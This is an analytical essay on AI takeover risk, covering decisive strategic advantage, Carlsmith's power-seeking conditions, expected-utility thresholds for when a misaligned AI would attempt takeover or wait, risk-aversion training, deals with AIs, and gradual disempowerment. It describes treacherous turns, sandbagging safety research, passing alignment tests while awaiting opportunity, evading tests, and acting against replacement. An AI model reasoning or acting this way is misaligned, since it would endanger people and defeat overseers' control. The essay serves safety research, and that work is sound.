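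Whether the AI would succeed depends on its circumstances. A trained tennis player at the service line, with a racquet and ball, has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she still has the general ability, but she can't serve now. An AI on a computer with no outside connection may be in the same position. We should treat a DSA as a specific ability, since it concerns whether the AI could win from its current position, against existing safeguards. The general ability still matters, because an engineer might give the AI the opportunity it lacks within minutes by connecting that computer to the internet.

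Ignorance can remove an ability or only hide it from whoever has it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that, when asked, he could pick a card that was either red or black from a pack, but could not pick a red one. Suppose an AI has 52 plans for taking over that look equally good, and only one would work. It can carry out any of them, including the right one, but if it tried to take over it would almost certainly choose a wrong one, so it has no DSA. Another AI has found a plan that would work but expects it to fail, because it overestimates the security of the world's data centres. This AI would win if it tried, so it has a DSA. People are protected from it only by its false belief, which a leaked security audit could correct.

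An agent that can't try is a harder case. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, which remind him of drops of blood. His aversion is so strong that he can't choose one. It is true that he would take one if he chose to, yet he seems unable to take one. Training might similarly leave an AI so averse to harming people that it couldn't form the intention to take over, even though it would win if it tried.

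For judging danger, it is better to say that this AI has a DSA that its motives prevent it from using, even though in ordinary speech we might say it is unable to take over. A thief who copied the model might train away its aversion in a few days, but could not so easily give a weak model the ability to defeat the world.

Christopher Peacocke tried to repair the conditional analysis by requiring that the possibility of trying be a close one, meaning that we can't reasonably rely on the agent not trying. The usual objection is that someone whose aversion is a passing mood can't take the red sweet, even though the mood could lift at any moment. An AI's aversion might be like this if it held in ordinary conversations but lapsed after an unusual instruction. Some philosophers now treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts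 of abilities*, show that this view shares some of the conditional analysis's problems.

The outcome of a single attempt doesn't settle whether an AI has a DSA, because it may be due to luck. Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime but doesn't have the ability to hit it. Similarly, suppose an AI needs a six-digit code to take over the world and guesses it on its only attempt. It never had a DSA, because its chance of success was one in a million. A good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to hole it, and an AI that would win 95 times in 100 has a DSA even if its one attempt fails.

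The conditional should therefore be that the AI would *probably* succeed across slightly different versions of the attempt, such as on different days or with different people on duty. How good the odds must be before an AI would act is a separate question. With these changes, an AI has a DSA if an attempt to take over from its actual situation would probably succeed, regardless of what now keeps it from trying.

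### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States may once have been able to dominate the world and chosen not to. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. The American stockpile was small for most of that time, with nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which is based heavily on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes two ways of using the monopoly. One was preventive war, in which the United States would build up its arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and, if necessary, strike first to destroy its capacity to develop a bomb. It had supporters on both left and right. The socialist philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, favoured it at times, and the mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate.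 Senior officers also argued for it, but according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, it never got beyond a strategy exercise.

The other way was to use the monopoly to bargain for international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, offering to hand its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto on nuclear matters, so none of them could block its own punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that countries aligned with the United States could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed. If it had worked, the result would have resembled a singleton formed by agreement, but with control over only one technology.

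It is doubtful that the United States could have won a preventive war. Its nuclear stockpile was probably too small for a decisive attack on Soviet cities, at least in the first two years. One reader of Grace's guide to *Superintelligence* pointed out that the Soviet Union had a strong air force and good air defences in 1945, so American bombers might not have reached their targets. Losing a few cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

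American planners had similar doubts. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

Whether the United States would have succeeded if it had tried also depends on whether the attempt includes time to prepare. An order in 1946 to attack at once would almost certainly have failed. An attempt that began in 1946 with a rush to build bombs and ended with a strike in early 1949 would have had a better chance. Even then, Harmon's estimate suggests that the United States would have been far from ruling the world.

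The monopoly is therefore weak evidence that the holder of a real DSA would leave it unused, since the United States may never have had one. It is better evidence of how reluctant a government can be to attack, because some of the people urging the United States to do so thought it would win.

### Why people hold back when an AI might not

Bostrom thought that several things restrain human organisations from using a DSA, and that an AI might lack all of them.

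Aversion to risk is one reason an actor that could win might not try. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it, because the loss would hurt them more than the gain would help. A state will rarely risk all its territory to gain another 10%. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value the second trillion exactly as much as the first, and would then accept any such bet at slightly better than even odds. Another reader of Grace's guide suggested that the United States would probably have turned down an even chance of global hegemony if the alternative was destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules might take it.

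Moral rules also restrain people. A first strike in the late 1940s would have meant bombing perhaps 20 Soviet cities, and the American public might not have supported it. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was still hearing arguments for preventive war when the Soviet Union had bombs but no good way to deliver them to America. He objected to the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

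The third restraint is internal disagreement. Suppose a movement with 60% of a country's support is strong enough to strip the other 40% of power. A faction with 31 of those 60 points could then turn on the remaining 29, so anyone who might end up in the smaller faction has a reason to oppose the first seizure of power. Dialogue Review describes an AI as a single coherent entity that doesn't have to worry about such a split.

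An AI may or may not have these restraints. Its attitude to risk depends on its goals, and an AI that wanted only a modest, secure supply of computing power would have little reason to gamble. Developers also try to train moral rules into their models, though it is uncertain how reliably the models would follow them when the stakes were high. The claim about internal unity is strongest for copies that all want the same result. If each of a million copies wants to preserve itself, they have the same problem as the movement with 60% support.

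Better technology could also weaken human restraint. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Eisenhower's objection would not apply to such a weapon, so a government that had refused to bomb cities might be willing to use it.

### Whether a weapon nobody would use gives an advantage

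Bostrom distinguished having a DSA from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* instead counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could plausibly have the political will to use it. It argues that a weapon its owner would never use, even to retaliate, can hardly count as a DSA.

This is most persuasive for advantages that work through threats. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when rivals know about them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they found out. A nuclear arsenal is public, and threatening to use it may be enough to make others back down. But the threat would gain nothing if everyone knew that a pacifist president would never launch. A secret drone swarm can't threaten anyone while it stays secret, so an owner unwilling to use it also gains nothing.

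Including willingness in the definition of a DSA is a problem because willingness can change much faster than weapons. Suppose a president has a weapon that could disarm every rival but has sworn never to use it, and then loses an election to someone who would. Under this definition, the country may acquire a DSA on inauguration day, although its arsenal hasn't changed. Rivals that had prepared only for countries with DSAs would have no time to respond.

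The word "plausibly" reduces this problem because, like Peacocke's amendment, it requires only that an attempt be a close enough possibility. But people would then have to agree on whether an AI would plausibly try to take over, which is one of their main disagreements.

Defining a DSA to include the will to use it would also confuse the argument for AI takeover, whose first premise is only about ability. An optimist could reject that premise by arguing that the AI is well behaved, even if it could defeat every government on Earth. A pessimist who has shown only that an AI is strong enough to win might seem to have shown that it would attack.

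The proposal's best example does not require willingness to be part of the definition. A democracy could not use a pathogen that kills 99% of humanity, mainly because the attack would kill the citizens whose safety and freedom it was meant to secure. We can rule out that weapon by specifying what losses the holder could accept and still achieve its aim. A state that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed, but holds back because it thinks that would be wrong, is different because it could achieve its aim.

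It therefore seems better to separate an AI's ability to win from its willingness to try. Once an AI is able to win, safety depends on its motives alone. Locks, monitoring systems and armies all help determine whether an AI has a DSA, because it has to be able to overcome them. Once it has one, they would probably fail to stop it. An AI that didn't know its own strength might still hold back, but a system capable of defeating the world would probably soon realize that it could.

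### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally choose to attempt a takeover. Some of these conditions concern the AI's ability, some its motives, and a few both.

| Condition | What it requires | Ability or motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to plan | The AI can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out. | Ability |
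| Behaviour driven by planning | It is acting on a plan in this case. A model that can plan may still produce an answer without doing so. | Neither alone |
| Coherent execution | It sticks to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. | Mostly ability |
| A search that includes takeover | It knows enough to see a route to takeover, and it considers taking it. | Both |
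| Concern for outcomes | It wants to cause certain results in the world. | Motive |
| A long enough time horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and be useful. | Motive, though a faster AI needs less patience |
| Satisfaction without takeover | Its best peaceful alternative is not too attractive. | Motive, and what people offer it |
| Ambition | It values the world it would have after a successful takeover. | Motive |
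| Inhibition | It doesn't object too strongly to what it would have to do on the way. | Motive |
| Chance of success | It thinks its best plan has a good enough chance of working. | Ability, as the AI judges it |
| Aversion to failure | It doesn't mind too much what would happen if it tried and failed. | Motive |

Greater ability makes several of the motive conditions easier to meet. An AI with five minutes to fetch a cup of coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month, but it might gain something if it could take over in one minute. Ambition also depends on what the AI would win. Someone might happily accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom but not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. A stronger AI is more likely to be able to take the kingdom intact.

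Inhibitions also matter less when there are many ways to win. An AI with a firm rule against lying might find a plan that misled people without meeting its own definition of a lie. But if its only route to power is to hack data centres, an aversion to hacking could stop it. And if success is almost certain, the AI has little reason to think about failure.

Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument for AI takeover relies very heavily on the assumption that takeover would be easy, almost certain to succeed and possible by many methods. Bostrom described an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. If taking over the world meant leaving home for a month, they would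 probably stay and accept being slightly less sure that they had made the paperclip.

The appeal of nearly unlimited power to almost any agent also depends on that power being within reach. When an AI is further from it, we need to know much more about what the AI wants, and arguments that most possible motives would favour takeover are less useful. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a comparison to cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't start. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can shape an AI's motives as reliably as engineers assemble cars.

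These links between ability and motive also make good behaviour hard to interpret. A weak AI that would never want to take over may behave exactly like one that is holding back because it would lose. If both became much stronger without changing their goals, only the first would remain safe.

### What METR's review implies

Anthropic's case that its models are safe combines claims about ability, motive and safeguards. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It was less confident in its safeguards, judging it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is,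 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

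A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk from an older model, Claude Opus 4, was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. Limited ability is a good reason to consider a particular model safe, but it is little evidence that the model's successors will be.

The risk of a takeover is the chance that a model would try multiplied by the chance that it would succeed if it did. Suppose these are 5% and 0.1%. The risk is then 0.005%, or one in 20,000. If a later model has the same motives but a 50% chance of success, the risk is 2.5%, or one in 40. That is a 500-fold increase, even though alignment training has become no worse. To bring the risk back to one in 20,000, developers would have to reduce the chance of an attempt from 5% to 0.01%. These figures are optimistic, because a model with a better chance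 of winning would also have more reason to try.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation, that its models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Developers who rely on their models' limited ability for safety could therefore lose that protection before they noticed.

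They would then have to rely on evidence about motives, which is much less developed. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. More tests of the same kind might not help, since a model waiting for a real opportunity could pass them all.

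Safeguards offer some protection in the meantime. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which drew on tests of internal models at four companies, sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Safeguards that deny an AI opportunities, like keeping the tennis player away from her racquet, can work even if the AI has bad motives. But as AIs get stronger, they need fewer opportunities, so the same safeguards would give less protection each year.

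Carlsmith hopes that AI systems too weak to take over will help people improve alignment research and security before stronger ones arrive. That depends on whether the weaker systems actually try to help. A model that wanted its successors to escape could deliberately do poor safety research, even if it were far from having a DSA.

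## What odds of success a misaligned AI would need before acting

An AI that would probably fail to take over might still try if it expected little from not trying. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AI systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it, and argued that a lower chance of success gives an AI less motive for conflict. The chance of success it would need depends on how it values winning, failing and not trying.

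### The threshold

Let Uw be the value to the AI of winning, Uf of failing and U0 of not trying. If its chance of success is p, its expected utility from trying is pUw + (1 − p)Uf. An AI that maximises expected utility tries when this is greater than U0, which means when

p > p* = (U0 − Uf) / (Uw − Uf).

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up if it tries and fails, and the bottom is the difference between winning and failing. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, we can set Uw at 1 and Uf at 0, which makes the threshold p* equal to U0. An AI that is content with its prospects might have a U0 of 0.9, so it would need a 90% chance of success. Another AI with the same abilities and goals might expect its developers to replace it next month with a model that has different goals. Its U0 might be 0.02, and it would then try with anything better than a 2% chance.

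The other two values matter as well.

| The AI's situation | U0 | Uf | Uw | Chance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has fair prospects and would lose everything by failing | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| It has fair prospects and would suffer little by failing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 17% |
| It thinks failure would be far worse than destruction | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 75% |
| It has poor prospects and would rule alone | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
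| It has poor prospects and would share power equally with three other systems | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 40% |
| It hates what it would have to do to win | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | No chance is good enough |

If a developer responded to a failed attempt by restarting the same AI in the same job, Uf would be almost equal to U0. The threshold would then be close to zero, because the AI would have almost nothing to lose by trying.

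Five of Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power correspond to terms in the formula. U0 is how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover. Ambition raises Uw and inhibitions lower it, while aversion to failure lowers Uf. The AI's own estimate of its chance of success is p. Carlsmith adds that a takeover would appeal much less to Bostrom's one-paperclip AI if there were even a 1% chance of people shutting it down and destroying the paperclip. If that AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, U0 is 0.999, so a 99% chance of success is too low for it to attempt a takeover.

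### Attitudes to risk

Suppose an AI is sure of getting 1% of all resources if it cooperates. If it tries to take over, it gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, it needs a 1% chance of success. If it values them by their square root, its sure share is worth √0.01 = 0.1, and it needs a 10% chance. If it values them by their square, it needs a chance of one in 10,000.

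All three AIs might want paperclips and nothing else, so knowing an AI's final goal doesn't tell us what odds it would accept.

### Why an AI might wait, and why it might not

Many writers expect a misaligned AI to wait until it is almost sure to win. *Treacherous Turn* summarises Bostrom's version of this idea, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. The formula gives the same result for a patient AI without rivals, because U0, the value of not trying today, includes the chance to try later. Suppose such an AI cares only about taking over and has a 60% chance of success now and a 99% chance in a year. If nothing can happen to it in the meantime, its U0 is 0.99, so it will not act now.

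An AI that waits for better odds may lose its chance to act. Sotala imagines two AI systems, each of which could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. An AI would also lose its chance if a newer model replaced it or people discovered what it wanted.

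We can put these dangers together as a probability, h, that the AI loses its opportunity in the next month. If it gets nothing when it fails or loses the opportunity, it gains by waiting another month only if

(1 − h) × (next month's chance of success) > (this month's chance).

If h, the chance that the AI loses its opportunity while waiting, is 5%, an AI whose chance of success would rise from 40% to 44% should wait, because 0.95 × 0.44 is 0.418, which is more than 0.40. An AI whose chance would rise from 80% to 82% should act now, because 0.95 × 0.82 is 0.779, which is less than 0.80. If h is 20%, even the AI with a 40% chance of success should act now, because 0.80 × 0.44 is 0.352. Waiting for near-certainty makes sense only if h is very small or the AI's chances are still improving quickly.

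Replacement is a realistic danger, since AI companies release new leading models every few months. But it would matter less to a model that expected its successor to share its goals.

Sotala suggests that an AI that acts early might only want more autonomy, so that it could resist a takeover by a stronger AI. Autonomy is worth less to it than world domination, but its chance of success may be much higher.

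In one of Sotala's scenarios, many developers build AI systems that are not yet enormously capable. Many of these systems reason that another system may be ahead of them. They turn against people although they expect to fail, because they think holding back would be even worse for them. People eventually contain them, but only after the systems have done catastrophic damage.

Poor odds for each system can still add up to a serious risk of takeover. If 20 systems try, each with an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33%. The expectation that others will attack can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of success, and values success at 1, failure at 0, and holding back at 0.3 if the others hold back but 0.01 if they attack. Attacking is then worth 0.05, so each system does whatever it expects the others to do.

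### AI systems that misjudge their odds

An AI compares the threshold with its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that this estimate is reasonably accurate, but notes that we can relax the assumption. An AI that needs a 50% chance of success will attack if it believes its chance is 60%, even if its real chance is only 5%. One that underestimates its chances may hold back from an attempt that would have worked.

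Overestimates and underestimates of the odds do not cancel out when many AI systems face the choice, because only the overconfident ones act. Suppose 1,000 systems each require a 50% chance of success before acting, but their real chance is 5%. If 2% of them overestimate their chances by enough, 20 will try. On average one will succeed, although none would have tried if it had known its real odds.

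Developers can lower an AI's estimate of its odds of success by testing it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that a model in training will probably recognise that any seeming opportunity to take over might be a test. If an AI thinks there is a 90% chance that an opportunity is a test, and an 80% chance that it would succeed if the opportunity were real, it should estimate its overall chance of success at 8%. This deterrent weakens as models get better at telling tests from real situations.

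### AI systems that do not maximise expected utility

The formula may not describe real AI systems well. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies found signs of human decision-making habits in language models. One is loss aversion, or counting a loss more heavily than an equal gain. An AI whose prospects lie halfway between failing and winning would normally need a 50% chance of success, but if it counted losses double, it would need 67%. Another habit is probability weighting, or treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is. An AI that treated a 1% chance as 5% might attempt a takeover that, according to the formula, it should avoid.

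Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2–8%. The models were making economic decisions, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it could seize power.

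Some dangerous systems may never consider a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were looking for test answers. A reader commenting on a Redwood Research post about the incident doubted that it was good evidence of an eventual takeover, but wrote that a capable system with one narrow objective, real tools and weak boundaries can be dangerous without a hidden long-term plan. Such a system may not consider what happens if it fails. If so, it in effect treats Uf as equal to U0, and almost any chance of success is enough for it to act.

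### Training AI systems to avoid risk

If attitudes to risk affect the threshold, developers could try to train them. Forethought proposes making AI systems averse to risk in resources, such as money and computing power, as a backup in case they turn out to be misaligned. The recommended utility function for an AI with wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

A larger α makes the AI more risk-averse. Forethought mostly uses an α of 0.01. Utility then rises quickly over the first few hundred dollars and can never exceed 1, so the whole universe is worth barely more to the AI than $1,000. Economists call this kind of preference constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich it becomes.

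An AI that is certain of receiving a payment of x dollars if it cooperates, and would have nothing if it rebelled and failed, would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 1 − e^(−0.01x). A payment of $100 raises this threshold to 63%, and $800 raises it to 99.97%. Forethought also considers an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and only a 51% chance of being paid as promised. It would cooperate for about $394, which is about 10 cents a day when spread over time.

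Paying a million copies would cost about $100,000 a day if each copy cared only about its own pay. If the copies cared equally about one another's pay, a single wage would be enough. With an α 10,000 times smaller, Forethought calculates that each AI would need about $1,000 a day. A million copies that cared only about their own pay would then cost $1 billion a day, which a company could afford only if their work was worth at least that much.

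An AI that was too averse to risk, however, might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but its caution has to hold when it has a chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caution carries over. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then offered it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. The model chose the safe option of cooperating about 2% of the time before training and between 39% and 70% of the time afterwards, depending on the method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. If an AI had an independent 70% chance of refusing each opportunity to rebel, it would have only about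 a 3% chance of refusing ten in a row.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to give four models a cautious character. They wrote first-person descriptions of an AI that prefers modest, reliable pay to a gamble on far more, then trained the models to act as though they always had such a description in front of them. Statements about the model's character worked better than rules for particular situations.

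Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the questions, for example by placing the decision inside a larger piece of work. With the best versions of this training, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on examples in the original format. On the two Gemma models, training on examples did as well or better.

All four models also became more inclined toward short-term rewards. This could make a takeover that needed years of preparation less attractive. But it would also make promises of later payment less effective and give an AI that did want to take over less reason to wait for better odds.

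A hypothetical choice between sums of money is very different from a real chance to seize power. An ambitious AI that understood its training might also only pretend to be cautious. Forethought accepts both points but gives reasons for hope. Trainers can easily check whether a model has chosen correctly between two gambles, and a model may learn caution before it is able to deceive them. In one experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The training could succeed even if the AI's goals were wrong, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would still be fairly safe if a modest number nearly satisfied it.

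### Offering AI systems a deal

A deal raises U0 by giving the AI something to lose. In 2010, Shulman proposed that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI could get by cooperating and what it could get by successful aggression. Forethought suggests paying AI systems in money or computing power and letting them spend it on what they want, subject to some vetting. People could pay them a wage for ordinary work, or a lump sum for revealing that they are misaligned.

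Deals are much harder to make with an AI that values resources linearly. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. That is far too much to give up, and the AI would probably not believe the offer. A risk-averse AI would accept a share small enough for people to offer, and the deal would give it a safe alternative to rebellion.

No deal works on an AI that thinks it is more likely to win than to receive its payment. If q is the probability it gives to payment, the threshold for Forethought's cautious AI is

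p* = q(1 − e^(−αx)),

which stays below q however large x is. An AI that is 99% sure of winning and 95% sure of payment will rebel whatever people offer. Forethought concedes that extremely powerful systems may be in this position and, like Carlsmith, hopes that weaker systems will have helped with safety research by then.

That makes trust essential. Developers control almost everything their AI sees, so it has little independent evidence that their promises are real. Some people will also make fake offers. Forethought suggests that companies publish their commitments, keep certain channels free of false offers, and build a record of paying. A charitable trust legally required to meet reasonable requests from AI systems could add some assurance, and the law could go further by letting AI systems own property and make contracts.

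The AI's own promises may be unreliable. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, discusses why people honour agreements with someone who can do nothing more for them. The usual explanation is that a good reputation helped our ancestors, and that a general sense of honour evolved more easily than one that worked only when reputation was at stake. An AI with a different history might have no such sense, which is a good reason not to pay it in advance for future loyalty. A daily wage relies less on promises because the AI gains by cooperating again each day, but only until its chance of winning rises above the threshold.

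Alignment research is particularly hard to buy because people may be unable to tell good work from bad. Forethought suggests delaying payment until they can. If that took five years, the $394 would rise to about $633. But the AI would also have to believe that five years later, in a world AI might have transformed, people would still exist, be able to pay, and keep their word.

Someone else could make the AI a better offer. Forethought replies that a cautious AI would take $394 from a company rather than the whole universe from a stranger it trusted slightly less. But then trust is the only protection against other offers, because a hostile government or a rival AI that the AI came to trust more than the company could buy its cooperation for a few hundred dollars.

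Cautious AI systems might also delay their rebellion until nobody could stop it. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this would remove the "warning shots", the failed attempts that might alert people in time. One reply was that paying an AI to produce compelling evidence of its own misalignment would have a similar effect without the damage. That is probably true for the researchers who examine the evidence, but a confession that a company had paid for might convince the public and foreign governments much less than an attack would. Still, deliberately leaving AI systems bold enough to attack would mean accepting some chance that one of them would win.

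### Attempts without a decisive advantage

An AI might attempt a takeover without a DSA, because one with a threshold of 2% will act long before it is likely to win. An AI with a 95% chance of success has a DSA by most standards, but it would still hold back if its threshold was 99.97%. The takeover argument's premise that an AI will try therefore needs evidence about what the AI expects to happen if it doesn't try, and not just evidence that it has a DSA and goals that a takeover would serve.

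The threshold also affects how much warning people could expect. If successive AI systems each tried with a 2% chance of success, there would be 49 failures on average before the first success, which would give people many chances to learn. If each tried with a 90% chance, the first attempt would usually succeed, so people would probably have no chance to learn. In practice, people would respond to early failures by tightening security or restricting AI, which could lower the next system's chances but also make it more desperate.

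A failed attempt could still be a catastrophe, since an AI can kill millions of people without coming close to ruling the world. Suppose each failure has an independent 5% chance of killing that many. The chance that at least one of 49 failures does so is about 92%. Failures by systems too weak to do much harm would be the most useful warnings, but they are also the easiest to dismiss as malfunctions. An attack that nearly succeeded would be much harder to dismiss, but it could kill millions of people.

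## Conquest and peaceful economic competition

An AI could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) refers to "technological and other advantages", which could include wealth or popularity. An AI that people pay, promote or vote for might gain as much control as one that defeats their armies.

### Force, coercion, exchange and consent

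In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which means taking something, from coercion, which means making its owner hand it over. Brute force doesn't depend on what the other side wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, while coercion works only on someone who has something to lose. In a passage quoted by the Stimson Center, Schelling adds that brute force succeeds when used, whereas the power to hurt works best when held back.

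An AI that disables a country's radar and fills its ministries with robots is using brute force. If it instead threatens to shut down the electricity grid unless parliament repeals a law, it is using coercion, which can work only if parliament is still able to pass laws.

Exchange and consent require no violence. In an exchange, the AI gives people something they prefer to what they give up, for instance by selling medicines and buying land with the profits. With consent, people give the AI authority because they think the AI should have it, as when a city council votes to let an AI set its budget.

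The same words can be an offer or a threat, depending on what happens to someone who refuses. Suppose an AI offers to supply a town with water in return for land. If the town already has enough water, the AI is proposing an exchange. If the AI has run the only waterworks for years and will close it unless the town gives up the land, the proposal is coercive. An AI can also switch methods. For example, it might earn money honestly, spend it on robots, and then begin to make threats.

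### An AI sector that outgrows everyone else

Suppose that businesses run by AI produce 1% of the world's output. They grow by 30% a year and the rest of the economy by 3%. The ratio between them then rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The AI sector reaches half of all output after

ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 19.7 years,

and 99% after twice as long, about 39.5 years. The table sets the world's output at the start to 100.

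| Year | AI sector | Everyone else | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 14 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 190 | 179 | 52% |
| 30 | 2,620 | 240 | 92% |
| 40 | 36,119 | 323 | 99% |

By year 40, nobody has stolen anything, and everyone else produces more than three times as much as at the start. They have gained power-to, at least over goods that factories can make more of, but their relative power has almost disappeared.

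The loss could matter even to people who don't care about their rank, because they could also lose land. If both sectors spend the same fraction of their income on land, people's share of land falls from 99% to less than 1%. They could buy three times as many shoes as before but would live on about a hundredth of the land. In Bales's terms, they would probably be disenfranchised, and incapacitated too if food and housing became unaffordable.

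All this assumes that the AI sector keeps its income. If people own a tenth of the sector, their income in year 40 is about 3,900, or 40 times what they began with. If they own all of it, they are richer still, but their power depends on whether they can still tell the businesses what to do. A forecast of AI's share of output is therefore a poor guide to human power unless it also covers ownership and control.

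### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people control institutions partly because institutions depend on them. People steer economies, states and cultures deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, so one that ruined its people would usually ruin itself. As AI replaces people, these systems depend on them less. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike does not hurt an employer who no longer needs the workers.

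Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they do useful work themselves. If AI does that work, businesses have less reason to produce what people want. People may not get much warning from wages, which rise at first in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, then collapse before automation is complete.

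Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so have less need to answer to their citizens. In the growth example, a government that taxed both sectors at the same rate would get 99% of its revenue from AI in year 40, so it could lose all of its citizens' taxes and barely change its budget. If AI systems also staffed the police, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

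Culture has always needed people to pass it on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even if no human community could survive adopting it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mostly harmless early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users wrote about it online, their posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

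Unlike a correlation DSA, this account doesn't require any AI to seek power, and every system might follow its instructions perfectly. Firms replace their staff because their competitors do, and governments adopt AI because their rivals do.

### Whether people could stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting to prevent this may not be enough, because using one institution to fix another can move the problem somewhere else. If a government used AI profits to support everyone, people would be protected from the labour market but would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. AI companies would also have money to spend on lobbying, as tobacco companies did, though many governments eventually restricted smoking despite this.

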